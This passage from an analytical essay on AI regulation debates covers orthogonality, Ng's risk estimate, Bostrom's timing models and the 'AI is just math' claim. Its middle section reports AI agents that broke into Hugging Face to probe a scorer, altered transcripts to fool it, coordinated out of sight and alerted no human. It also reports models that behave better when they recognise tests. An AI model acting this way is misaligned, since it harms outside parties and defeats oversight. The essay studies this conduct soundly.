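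Häggström's reply works well for an agent with one clear, fixed goal. He notes that people aren't like that, because we are often unsure what we want and let others influence us. Today's AI models seem closer to people. Developers do not write a single goal into them, and training can leave them with conflicting tendencies, so reflection might well change what they pursue. But Müller and Cannon's argument requires that change to be an improvement, and a system with muddled goals could also reason its way to worse ones.

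### Whether competition favours certain goals

Nick Land, a British philosopher, rejects the orthogonality thesis for another reason. In a 2013 blog post, "Against Orthogonality", he argued that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete one that serves any other goal, since time spent on something else, such as making paperclips, is time not spent getting smarter. Land therefore thinks that competition will make greater intelligence an end in itself, whereas Bostrom treats it as a means that many agents would want.

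Some later writers accept part of this argument. In "The Obliqueness Thesis" (2024), Jessica Taylor argues that greater intelligence limits which goals an agent is likely to have without leading every agent to the same goal, because some goals are harder than others to keep as an agent becomes more intelligent.

Competition could affect which AI systems survive. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because a mind can be possible without being successful. But an AI that wanted paperclips could put off making them, improve itself first, and compete just as well in the meantime. Even if Land's conclusion were correct, it wouldn't support the argument that intelligence is always good, because an AI that cared only about becoming more intelligent would have no more reason to look after people than one that cared only about paperclips.

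Competition between companies gives developers a commercial reason to train models that behave well, because customers want models that follow instructions and don't cause scandals. This supports the moderate intelligence argument better than anything in Land's writing. But customers and developers can only reward the behaviour they see, so they may also reward a model that behaves well mainly when someone is watching.

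### LeCun on the desire to dominate

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has long argued that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate. In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador traced that desire to evolution. Our ancestors were social animals that gained food and mates by rising in rank. AI lacks this history, so it need not have the desire. LeCun has also observed that orangutans are highly intelligent but solitary and have little interest in dominating one another, and that the smartest people are not usually the ones in charge.

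LeCun's claim that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate people is a good argument against the idea that an AI would turn hostile simply by becoming smarter. But it separates intelligence from motive, as the orthogonality thesis does, so it gives no reason to think that intelligence creates a desire to help people either. In humans both desires come from evolution and upbringing, and in AI they would have to come from how developers build and train it. LeCun seems to accept this, since he wants engineers to design AI systems around explicit objectives and guardrails. His view gives a reason to think that safe AI is possible, but not that it will come about without that design work.

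LeCun's argument also doesn't remove the problem of instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a desire for power. In an online debate in 2019, Stuart Russell pointed out that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. LeCun replied that this reason disappears once the coffee arrives, and that it would be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. In terms of the calculation above, he assumed that developers would keep V − U small. By 2026, however, developers were letting agents work on difficult tasks for days.

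### Capability and measured alignment

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. If intelligence brought better goals, more capable models should be less misaligned. Whether researchers find this trend depends on what they measure.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined general ability tests into a capability score for each of dozens of language models, then checked how closely results on safety tests correlated with it. More capable models were much better at judging everyday moral situations the way people do. They did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge because they knew more that could help someone make weapons.

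In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and other colleagues measured honesty separately from knowledge. They asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models knew more facts but were not more honest. Both studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026, but the results suggest that as models become more capable, their knowledge of what is true or right improves more reliably than their tendency to act on it.

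Anthropic's estimates of the risk from its own models have gone up as the models have become more capable. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A more capable model with the same flaws is more dangerous, so the higher rating doesn't show that the models' aims had become worse.

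### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, during which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, send three researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes as it works through a problem. The researchers inferred what agents "wanted" or "believed" from this text and from the agents' actions.

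OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

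The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI was not checking transcripts this way, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

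An AI tool classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could assign each agent more than one. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted task solutions or other agents' records, and 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or login details. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or returning a favour.

This fits part of the theory of instrumental convergence. The dull goal of passing a test led agents to seek passwords, internet access and control over other people's computers. The theory's prediction about self-preservation fits less well, because agents repeatedly risked their own runs in experiments that could help the others. One that had concluded it would probably fail anyway wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Bostrom had anticipated something like this, arguing that software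 can exist in many copies, so the survival of any one copy may matter less to it than the survival of its goal. Training may be a simpler explanation. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's team did not have the scope to investigate whether this was the cause.

The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task, and some asked whether the attack was ethical. One decided it was malicious and did not take part. Another continued the attack but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group for permission to email a dataset's owner, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely made much difference. Of 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack took off, over 90% joined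 in. One explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

These agents could state a moral objection and then ignore it, which counts against the moral realist's claim that understanding what is right motivates an agent to do it. A moral realist can reply that the agents were not superintelligent, or that writing that something is unethical is different from understanding why. Both replies are reasonable, but the argument then depends on machines that nobody has yet observed.

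The agents' teamwork also complicates the hopeful evidence about intelligence and cooperation. Cooperation in the human experiments benefited everyone in the game, but in this case hundreds of agents cooperated closely at the expense of a company outside the group.

The investigation has important limits. The researchers had six days at OpenAI and too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained small alterations that the agents had made while testing ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI set the range of dates, and METR and the company agreed on a list of questions that excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

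The test was also unusual in that many of its tasks were impossible and it lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to released models. It refutes the claim that capable systems always behave well, but it can't show that greater capability made the agents' aims worse, because it did not compare stronger agents with weaker ones.

### Other incidents and tests

Similar behaviour occurred when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network with real internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the evaluators had switched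 off safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models got into real systems without permission. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which turned out to be false. Some of the models' actions may therefore have come from a mistaken belief rather than a bad goal.

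Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. This is some of the better reassuring evidence, since it suggests that such behaviour is rare. But the scan relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had picked out, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases. The problem also extends beyond two companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026).

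Tests can also make a model look better aligned than it is. A model that can recognise a test may behave well because it is being tested. Greater intelligence could therefore raise a model's alignment score by helping it recognise tests, without improving its behaviour outside them.

Researchers have no agreed solution to this problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues that it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model or only taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

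METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was fairly light, since it relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. METR gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, making the models more intelligent would weaken the main reason for thinking them safe, unless their alignment also improved.

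## Whether a beneficial technology should go unregulated

Even if AI turns out to be good for the world on balance, despite the problems with alignment, rules that slow or restrict it do not necessarily do harm. The intelligence argument depends on the assumption that they do, which confuses the total benefit of a technology with the effect of a particular rule.

Medicines save millions of lives a year, yet most countries forbid companies to sell a new one until trials have shown that it works and is reasonably safe. People can judge that rule by comparing the harm that trials prevent with the drawbacks of trials, including the harm to patients who have to wait, without adding up all the good that medicine does.

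Regulation can also make a technology more useful. Patients can't test medicines themselves, and they take pills from companies they know nothing about partly because a regulator has checked the pills. In the 1920s, American aviation companies wanted federal regulation because they thought air travel would never reach its commercial potential while the public considered it dangerous. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926.

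A rule can also restrict one company without holding back a whole technology. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. Its competitor Waymo kept its permits and later expanded.

These cases show that a very valuable technology can be worth regulating, but not that AI needs its own version of a drug regulator. Ng agrees that some regulation is worthwhile, so his dispute with safety advocates is about which rules to have. In his 2023 statement to the Senate, he compared AI to electricity, but he also asked for good regulation of AI applications such as medical devices and lending software, and for more transparency from companies that reach many users. He opposes regulating the underlying technology, which he compares to regulating electric motors by their horsepower.

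### The case against slowing AI

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" bluntly makes the argument against delaying AI. It claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). A longer extract in TechRadar lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI could fix.

Calling delay "murder" is hard to defend, but the underlying argument is serious. If a treatment would save 10,000 people a year, a rule that delays it by a year leads to about 10,000 deaths, even though nobody can say which people would have been saved.

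Regulators also have an incentive to be too cautious. An official who approves a drug that kills people will hear from the victims' families and probably from politicians, but may hear from no one after delaying a good drug, because the people who die waiting for it often don't know it exists. The economist Milton Friedman made this criticism of the US Food and Drug Administration decades ago.

That incentive is real, but it doesn't show how often regulators get the balance wrong. The same agency's caution kept thalidomide off the US market in the early 1960s. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, very few of them American. Bengio uses thalidomide as an example of companies putting the public at risk for profit.

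John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, argues that governments should wait for problems to appear. He was responding to a July 2026 public letter from more than 200 economists and technology figures, including over a dozen Nobel laureates. The letter asked policymakers to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). On a Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane objected that people who admit they don't know what AI will do can't know which way to steer it. He said governments could respond to job losses "in real time if and when they occur". He took a similar view of safety, pointing out that no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps on his aeroplane, and that people made flying safer by fixing problems as they found them.

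Cochrane doesn't rule out regulation, but he wants anyone who proposes a rule to identify a market failure, show how the rule would fix it, and allow for the ways regulators fail. He says vague fears held back nuclear power and genetically modified crops for a generation. He particularly dislikes requiring models to be approved before release, because he expects officials to use the approval process for censorship, starting by asking the model who won the 2020 election.

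His earlier essay on AI and democracy goes further. According to a summary in Stanford Law School's *The Digitalist Papers*, it argues that free competition will address AI's ill effects, as it did in earlier technological revolutions, and that preemptive regulation will not. He writes of earlier technologies that "there has always been time to learn", in a passage quoted in *Cochrane's Law*. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a related legal argument, favouring durable general law, such as the right to compensation for an injury, over rules written in a hurry for a new technology.

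Cochrane's test is sensible, and severe AI risks pass its first part, which is whether a market failure exists. A developer that releases a dangerous model gets the revenue, while most of the people who might be harmed are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, a standard kind of market failure. Bengio makes this point about AI companies and compares them to fossil fuel companies. The rest of the test, whether a rule would fix the failure and at what cost, is harder to pass, and the result depends on the rule.

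### A measured benefit in medicine

Some of the benefits that delay could forfeit are no longer speculative. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses illness. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports the results. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

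If even half of that gap carried over to hospitals, keeping such systems from patients would do a lot of harm. But a simulated test can't show how many patients would live longer. Some would have got the right diagnosis a week later anyway, and others have untreatable diseases. Real patients forget symptoms and refuse tests, and doctors may ignore a computer's good advice or accept its bad advice. Generalists also normally send the hardest cases to a specialist.

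The study doesn't show that AI safety policy impedes diagnostic systems, either. A law requiring frontier developers to publish their safety plans would not keep such a system out of hospitals. Medical device rules might, but Ng supports those. Licensing frontier models could cause some delay, since developers often build medical products on general models.

### When people can correct a mistake

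Cochrane is largely right about the history. The Air Commerce Act came more than twenty years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and Britain was also slow to regulate cars. The Adam Smith Institute's *We do rather love this debate over AI and regulation* notes that a law against being drunk in charge of a steam engine didn't extend to cars until 1925, and that Britain didn't introduce even basic driving tests until 1934. It concludes that people never weigh up a new technology in advance, and consider rules only once it is popular.

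Safety guidelines sometimes come before an industry develops. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a halt to certain gene-splicing experiments, and work went ahead under such guidelines when there was still little biotechnology industry. Learning from experience can also mean many deaths. More than 7,000 people died on Britain's roads in 1934, over four times as many as in a recent year, though there were far fewer vehicles.

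Still, Britain could learn from those deaths, because each crash killed a few people, everyone could see what had happened, and Parliament could change the law before the next year's crashes. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia also became safer through wide use rather than long pauses, and that AI is improving in the same way.

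Dealing with harms after they occur works when people can notice a harm, stop it, and survive it in the meantime. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice meets those conditions, but a dangerous open-weight model does not, because its developer can't recall it. Human extinction doesn't meet them either, and no court could award compensation for it.

Bengio points out that laws, agencies and treaties take years or even decades to set up, while nobody knows when the most dangerous systems will arrive. Ng suggests that new cures could be an early warning of biological weapons, because he expects well-funded drug companies to use AI to produce many cheap cures before a terrorist group could use it to make a deadly organism. That would help, but the warning could come too late because cures, unlike weapons, have to pass trials.

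### Comparing a rule's costs and benefits

The comparison can be written as a formula. A rule is worth having if

Δp × H > C + B

where Δp is the amount by which the rule reduces the probability of a harm, H is the size of the harm, C is the cost of complying, and B is the benefit lost because the rule slows or prevents something useful. All the costs have to be in the same units, such as lives or money. If a rule affects several harms, the left side is the sum over all of them.

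Andreessen's claim that any deceleration will lead to deaths means that B is greater than zero. Even if this is true of every AI rule, it doesn't show that any of them was a mistake, because the left side could still be larger. Ng adds that AI may help people deal with pandemics and climate change. That help also belongs in B. A rule that makes the harm more likely has a negative Δp, so it fails however small B is.

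Ng is unusual among critics of AI safety policy in having offered numbers. In his Senate statement he estimated the chance that AI would "take over" and cause human extinction in the next 100 years, by multiplying the probabilities of three steps:

1. A leading AI system picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to detect it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1%.
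3. The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone: less than 1%.

Multiplying 0.1% by 1% by 1% gives 1 in 10 million. Ng calls the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, though he believes the risk is vanishingly small. Among 8 billion people, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction means 800 expected deaths. That figure is an average over all possible outcomes, including the very few in which everyone dies and the rest, in which nobody dies this way.

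US agencies typically value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that price, a rule that removed all of the extinction risk Ng estimates would be worth about $10 billion over the century, or $100 million a year, and a rule that removed a tenth of it would be worth $10 million a year. So if Ng is right, extinction risk alone could justify only cheap rules, at least if we don't count future generations.

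The result depends heavily on the second step. Anyone multiplying probabilities like this has to estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. If a leading system has gone rogue, something was probably wrong with how its developer trained or tested it, and other developers use similar methods, so AI systems may fail together. For example, none of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human. Most of them were copies of the same model, though, which makes a shared failure more likely than it would be among competitors' systems.

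The table shows what happens if the second step has a 50% chance, and what a total risk of 1% would mean. Only the first row is Ng's estimate, and the others are illustrations.

| Assumption | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Ng's hypothetical estimate | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Illustration: second step raised from 1% to 50% | 1 in 200,000 | 40,000 |
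| Illustration: total risk of 1% | 1 in 100 | 80 million |

Changing that number multiplies the result by fifty. Ng's first step is also questionable. He supports it partly by saying that today's systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm, but a system can know this and act otherwise. His estimate also covers only one route to disaster, and he discusses cyberattacks and biological weapons separately. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues examine similar reasoning, which they call the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025).

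A total risk of 1% is lower than the median estimate in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Ng distrusts such surveys because people tend to overestimate very small probabilities, and he thinks working through the steps gives a more sensible answer. But when an estimate is very small, the chance of having made a mistake can be much larger than the estimate itself. If someone is 99% sure that Ng is right and thinks there is a 1% chance that the true risk is 1%, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times Ng's figure.

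Ng could reply that this reasoning would justify worrying about almost anything. He says he can't prove that AI won't kill everyone, but he also can't prove that our radio signals won't lead aliens to wipe us out. This reply works against a risk when there is no evidence that it is more than possible. There is some evidence for AI risk, since researchers have watched AI agents break into real companies' computers, though there is a large gap between such break-ins and extinction.

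### How much delay a safer AI is worth

Bengio replies to people who want to accelerate AI development that doubling life expectancy would not be worth a risk that everyone would die or lose their freedom. He would rather "find the cure for cancer a bit later" and use the time for research on controlling AI. Many people would die because of that delay, since cancer kills about 10 million people a year, or about an eighth of 1% of the world's population. Delaying a complete cure by a year would therefore save lives on average if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point.

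Barnett supports acceleration, but he accepts that some delay can be justified if it lowers the risk of extinction. He says a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay would not be worthwhile for one percentage point. About 62 million people die each year from all causes. A ten-point reduction would prevent 800 million expected deaths, so the one-year delay is a good trade even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year.

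It is less clear whether a ten-year delay would be worthwhile, because that depends on how many deaths AI could prevent. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would prevent 80 million expected deaths, and 620 million people would die during the ten years. The delay would therefore do more harm than good if AI could have prevented all of those deaths, but not if it could have prevented only a tenth of them, or 62 million. Barnett also opposes a pause because he believes that extinction is very unlikely and that a delay would hardly reduce the risk.

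### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, who has also done much to make people worry about AI, makes the most detailed case against a long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He writes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligent AI might be able to cure disease and ageing.

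His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left to live without it, and he supposes that it would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%. This limit is so high mostly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

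Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. In this model, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and research lowers this risk by a twentieth each year. Waiting a year reduces the risk by one percentage point, which is too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, so launching at once is better. If research halved the risk every year, his formula gives a wait of about two and a half years, by which time the risk would be about 3%. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a twentieth each year, the best wait would be almost nine years, and the launch would still have a 32% chance of killing everyone.

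More elaborate versions account for people who care less about the distant future or who dislike risking their lives, and either change usually makes the wait longer. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after the first such system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and being ready to pause, typically for some months or a few years, before using the system widely.

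In another version, the developer tests the system repeatedly, launches it if the tests go well and keeps working on it if they don't. Bostrom points out that this can do better than any fixed delay if decision-makers act on the results. Supporters of mandatory testing want something similar, but Bostrom doubts that governments could define the safety standards precisely enough.

Häggström was appalled, and in *Full speed ahead!* he objects that Bostrom counts only people who are alive today. Bostrom says that he has left future generations for later work, and he notes that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity more likely to survive. Anyone who cares about future generations should therefore be willing to wait longer than these models suggest.

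Häggström also argues that most people would not accept a sizeable risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch, and complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of superintelligence.

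In the models, a 50% chance that everyone dies is also as bad as the certain death of half the population. Many people would consider the first much worse, because it could leave nobody to carry on. There may also be ways to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that if an effective treatment for ageing were coming anyway, it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

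He does not present the models as policy advice. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted online, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and the paper says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Good and bad rules

Bostrom lists many ways an attempt to pause AI could go wrong. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced suddenly and dangerously when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He also worries that badly designed rules would produce "safety theater", where companies fill in forms but the real risks stay the same. Such a rule would add costs to the right side of the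 formula without adding anything to the left.

These are good reasons to be careful with pauses and bans, but most of them are weak arguments against a duty to report serious incidents. Reporting delays almost nothing and gives officials the experience that Cochrane wants them to have before they regulate. Lawmakers can also give a rule an expiry date, which makes a mistake easier to correct. A rule that mainly protects large companies from competition, as Ng and Cochrane both fear, has a high B, because customers lose whatever the excluded companies would have made.

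Two people can therefore agree that AI is enormously beneficial and still disagree about a licensing law. They may differ about how likely a catastrophe is, whether people could recover from it, or whether the law would make it less likely.

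## The claim that AI is only mathematics

If the code argument is correct, nobody needs to work out the costs and benefits of AI rules, because governments cannot or may not impose them anyway. People who make the argument rely on one or more of four claims:

1. AI is mathematics, so it is not a proper object of law.
2. Nobody can define AI well enough to write a law about it.
3. Computer code is speech, which constitutions protect.
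4. Nobody can stop people from copying code, so rules on AI will fail.

Each claim could be true while the others are false. For example, a judge might hold that code is speech and still easily define an AI model. The claims about mathematics and definition are the most basic, because they imply that a law on AI would have no proper subject, even if governments were free to pass it and able to enforce it.

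### The brain as mathematics

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen tweeted in March 2024 that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". A year earlier he had written that "'Regulation' of AI (math) is the foundation of a new totalitarianism". *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument* (Hays, 2024) reports both remarks and a reply that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave at a conference that November. Amodei asked, "Isn't your brain just math?" He said that a neuron fires and sums up calculations, and that by the same reasoning "we shouldn't be afraid of Hitler, it's just math".

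Amodei's reply rebuts the view that AI must be harmless because it is mathematics. In his tweet, Andreessen makes a somewhat different claim, that governments can't restrict AI without restricting things people use for many other purposes. That is partly true, since a limit on AI chip sales does restrict chips. But it doesn't follow that the limit is wrong, or that it restricts mathematics in general.

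Law can't change what 2 plus 2 equals, but an AI model is a particular file of numbers, and running it means that somebody has bought chips, paid for electricity and perhaps connected the model to a bank account. Describing these actions as mathematics doesn't settle whether the law may regulate them. The argument also needs the premise that the law may not regulate any act that consists of calculations. Three familiar examples show that this premise is false.

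To make a bank transfer, a computer subtracts a number from one account and adds it to another. The arithmetic is the same whether the account holder ordered the payment or a thief did, but the thief's transfer is a crime.

A trading algorithm is a set of formulas for when to buy and sell. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Although nobody at Knight had meant to do any harm, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million for lacking adequate controls to stop bad orders before they reached the market.

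A computer virus is also just code. US law makes it a crime to spread one deliberately and damage other people's computers, but security researchers can keep copies to study.

Laws against theft and sabotage punish people for what they do with a calculation, but the rule that Knight broke required precautions before anyone knew whether the software would fail. Many critics of AI safety policy accept the first kind of law for AI and object to the second.

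### Regulating people without regulating synapses

*Regulating "AI" Is Confusing*, an essay by a former regulatory lawyer, accepts the comparison with the brain but draws the opposite conclusion from Amodei's. It argues that the law deals with harmful uses of human intelligence by forbidding acts such as fraud and pollution. There is no "National Synapse Committee", because no neuroscientist would know how to prevent crime by rearranging synapses. The essay recommends the same approach for AI, forbidding specific harms without regulating the linear algebra. It adds that people can use words, wheels and spreadsheets for good or ill, and that nobody sets up a national committee on spreadsheets because Bernie Madoff committed fraud.

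This is a much better argument than "AI is just math", because it is about where law should intervene rather than whether it can. But the law does more than punish people after they cause harm. Surgeons and airline pilots have to pass tests before they may work, and examiners assess what they do without inspecting their brains. Similarly, safety testers don't need to understand each of an AI model's weights to check whether it will help someone make a weapon.

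The essay's own example of well-targeted regulation, the federal list of dangerous biological agents, is also evidence against its conclusion. The list includes the Ebola virus, the smallpox virus and ricin. With narrow exceptions for research, the law forbids people to possess or transport the listed agents, whatever they plan to do with them. So the law already regulates some objects because of what they could do. A rule on AI models would be much harder to apply, though, because there is no test for a dangerous model comparable to the laboratory tests that identify Ebola with certainty.

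### Motors, blenders and cars

Ng makes the most serious version of the claim in his 2023 statement to the Senate, where he distinguishes a technology from its applications. The alternating-current electric motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. An AI system that engineers are still testing in a company's data centre is likewise a technology, "essentially a piece of math that can be used for many different applications". It becomes an application when engineers use it to build something with a particular purpose, such as software for medical diagnosis.

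Ng grants that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one. But either could run machinery in a laboratory that makes biological weapons, so he would regulate the weapons and not the motors. He thinks regulators should likewise look at an AI model's application rather than its size, because small models can also give bad medical advice or spread disinformation.

Ng defends use-based regulation, or rules on what people use AI for. Ellul (2022), in *Should we regulate Artificial Intelligence or some uses of software?*, gives another reason for it. Suppose a bank's software discriminates against some loan applicants. They suffer the same harm whether the software learned from data or a programmer wrote every rule, and the bank could avoid a law that covered only AI by switching to older methods. Ellul, a computer scientist at the University of Malta, asks, "Are we posing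 to regulate statistics?" He answers that we clearly are not, but that regulating statistical software in aviation makes sense. Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution made a similar distinction in June 2026, based on feasibility. He thinks governments can regulate applications, and already do, but that traditional regulation works less well on the development of the most capable systems.

Use-based regulation works well for loans because the harm depends on the setting, and banking regulators understand lending. It also suits Ng's examples of medical devices and self-driving cars.

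The motor analogy is not entirely accurate about the law, however. The United States sets energy-efficiency standards for electric motors that vary by horsepower, but these have nothing to do with danger, so they don't affect Ng's main point. Aircraft engines are a better counterexample. Aviation authorities certify an engine separately from the aircraft, and its manufacturer has to show, among other things, that it can safely take in a bird, which airlines and passengers could hardly test themselves.

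### The case for rules on models

Model-based regulation consists of rules that apply because of a model's own properties, such as its capabilities or training compute. Much of the case for it comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They define frontier AI models as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They argue that rules for particular sectors are valuable but would leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed.

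One reason is that a model has capabilities before anyone has chosen a use for it. Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict the next piece of text, and it gains abilities nobody specifically asked for. Anderljung and colleagues report that some abilities, such as a type of arithmetic and unscrambling words, have appeared suddenly as models grew, although researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. People can also find new abilities after release. For example, users discovered that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step.

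Hospitals will probably obey rules about medical AI. But if one of these abilities is helping to make a biological weapon, a rule on use comes too late, because a terrorist won't obey it. Ng could reply that the terrorist still needs a laboratory and materials, which the law can control. That is a good reason to control them, but if a model makes the remaining steps easier, that is a reason to regulate the model as well.

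Developers are also in the best position to test for such abilities. They can examine a model before its release, with and without its safeguards, and change it if they find a problem. A clinic that uses the model can check whether its diagnoses are right, but is unlikely to discover a hidden tendency to deceive. And because thousands of products may rely on one model, testing it once for severe risks is cheaper than having every business that uses it run the same tests.

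AI agents are a further reason, because they may act outside any intended use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were only supposed to be taking a test, and most of them were copies of an unreleased research model. By Ng's definition, that model was a technology and not yet an application, so he would have left it to its developer, even though it did real harm. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. An outside regulator watching only products would have been even less likely to notice it.

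A defender of use-based regulation could correctly say that breaking into computers is illegal whatever tool someone uses, but computer-crime law mostly applies after the break-in. The defender could also correctly say that running a security test is a use of AI. But if "use" includes a company's internal experiments, then use-based regulation covers the development of AI, which Ng wanted to keep unregulated.

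Anderljung and colleagues propose safety standards, enforcement that could include licences, and registration and reporting so that officials can see what companies are building. They acknowledge such a system could slow useful innovation, concentrate power in a few licensed companies and give governments powers they might abuse. They also say their definition of frontier AI is not precise enough to put into a regulation.

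### The case for rules on companies

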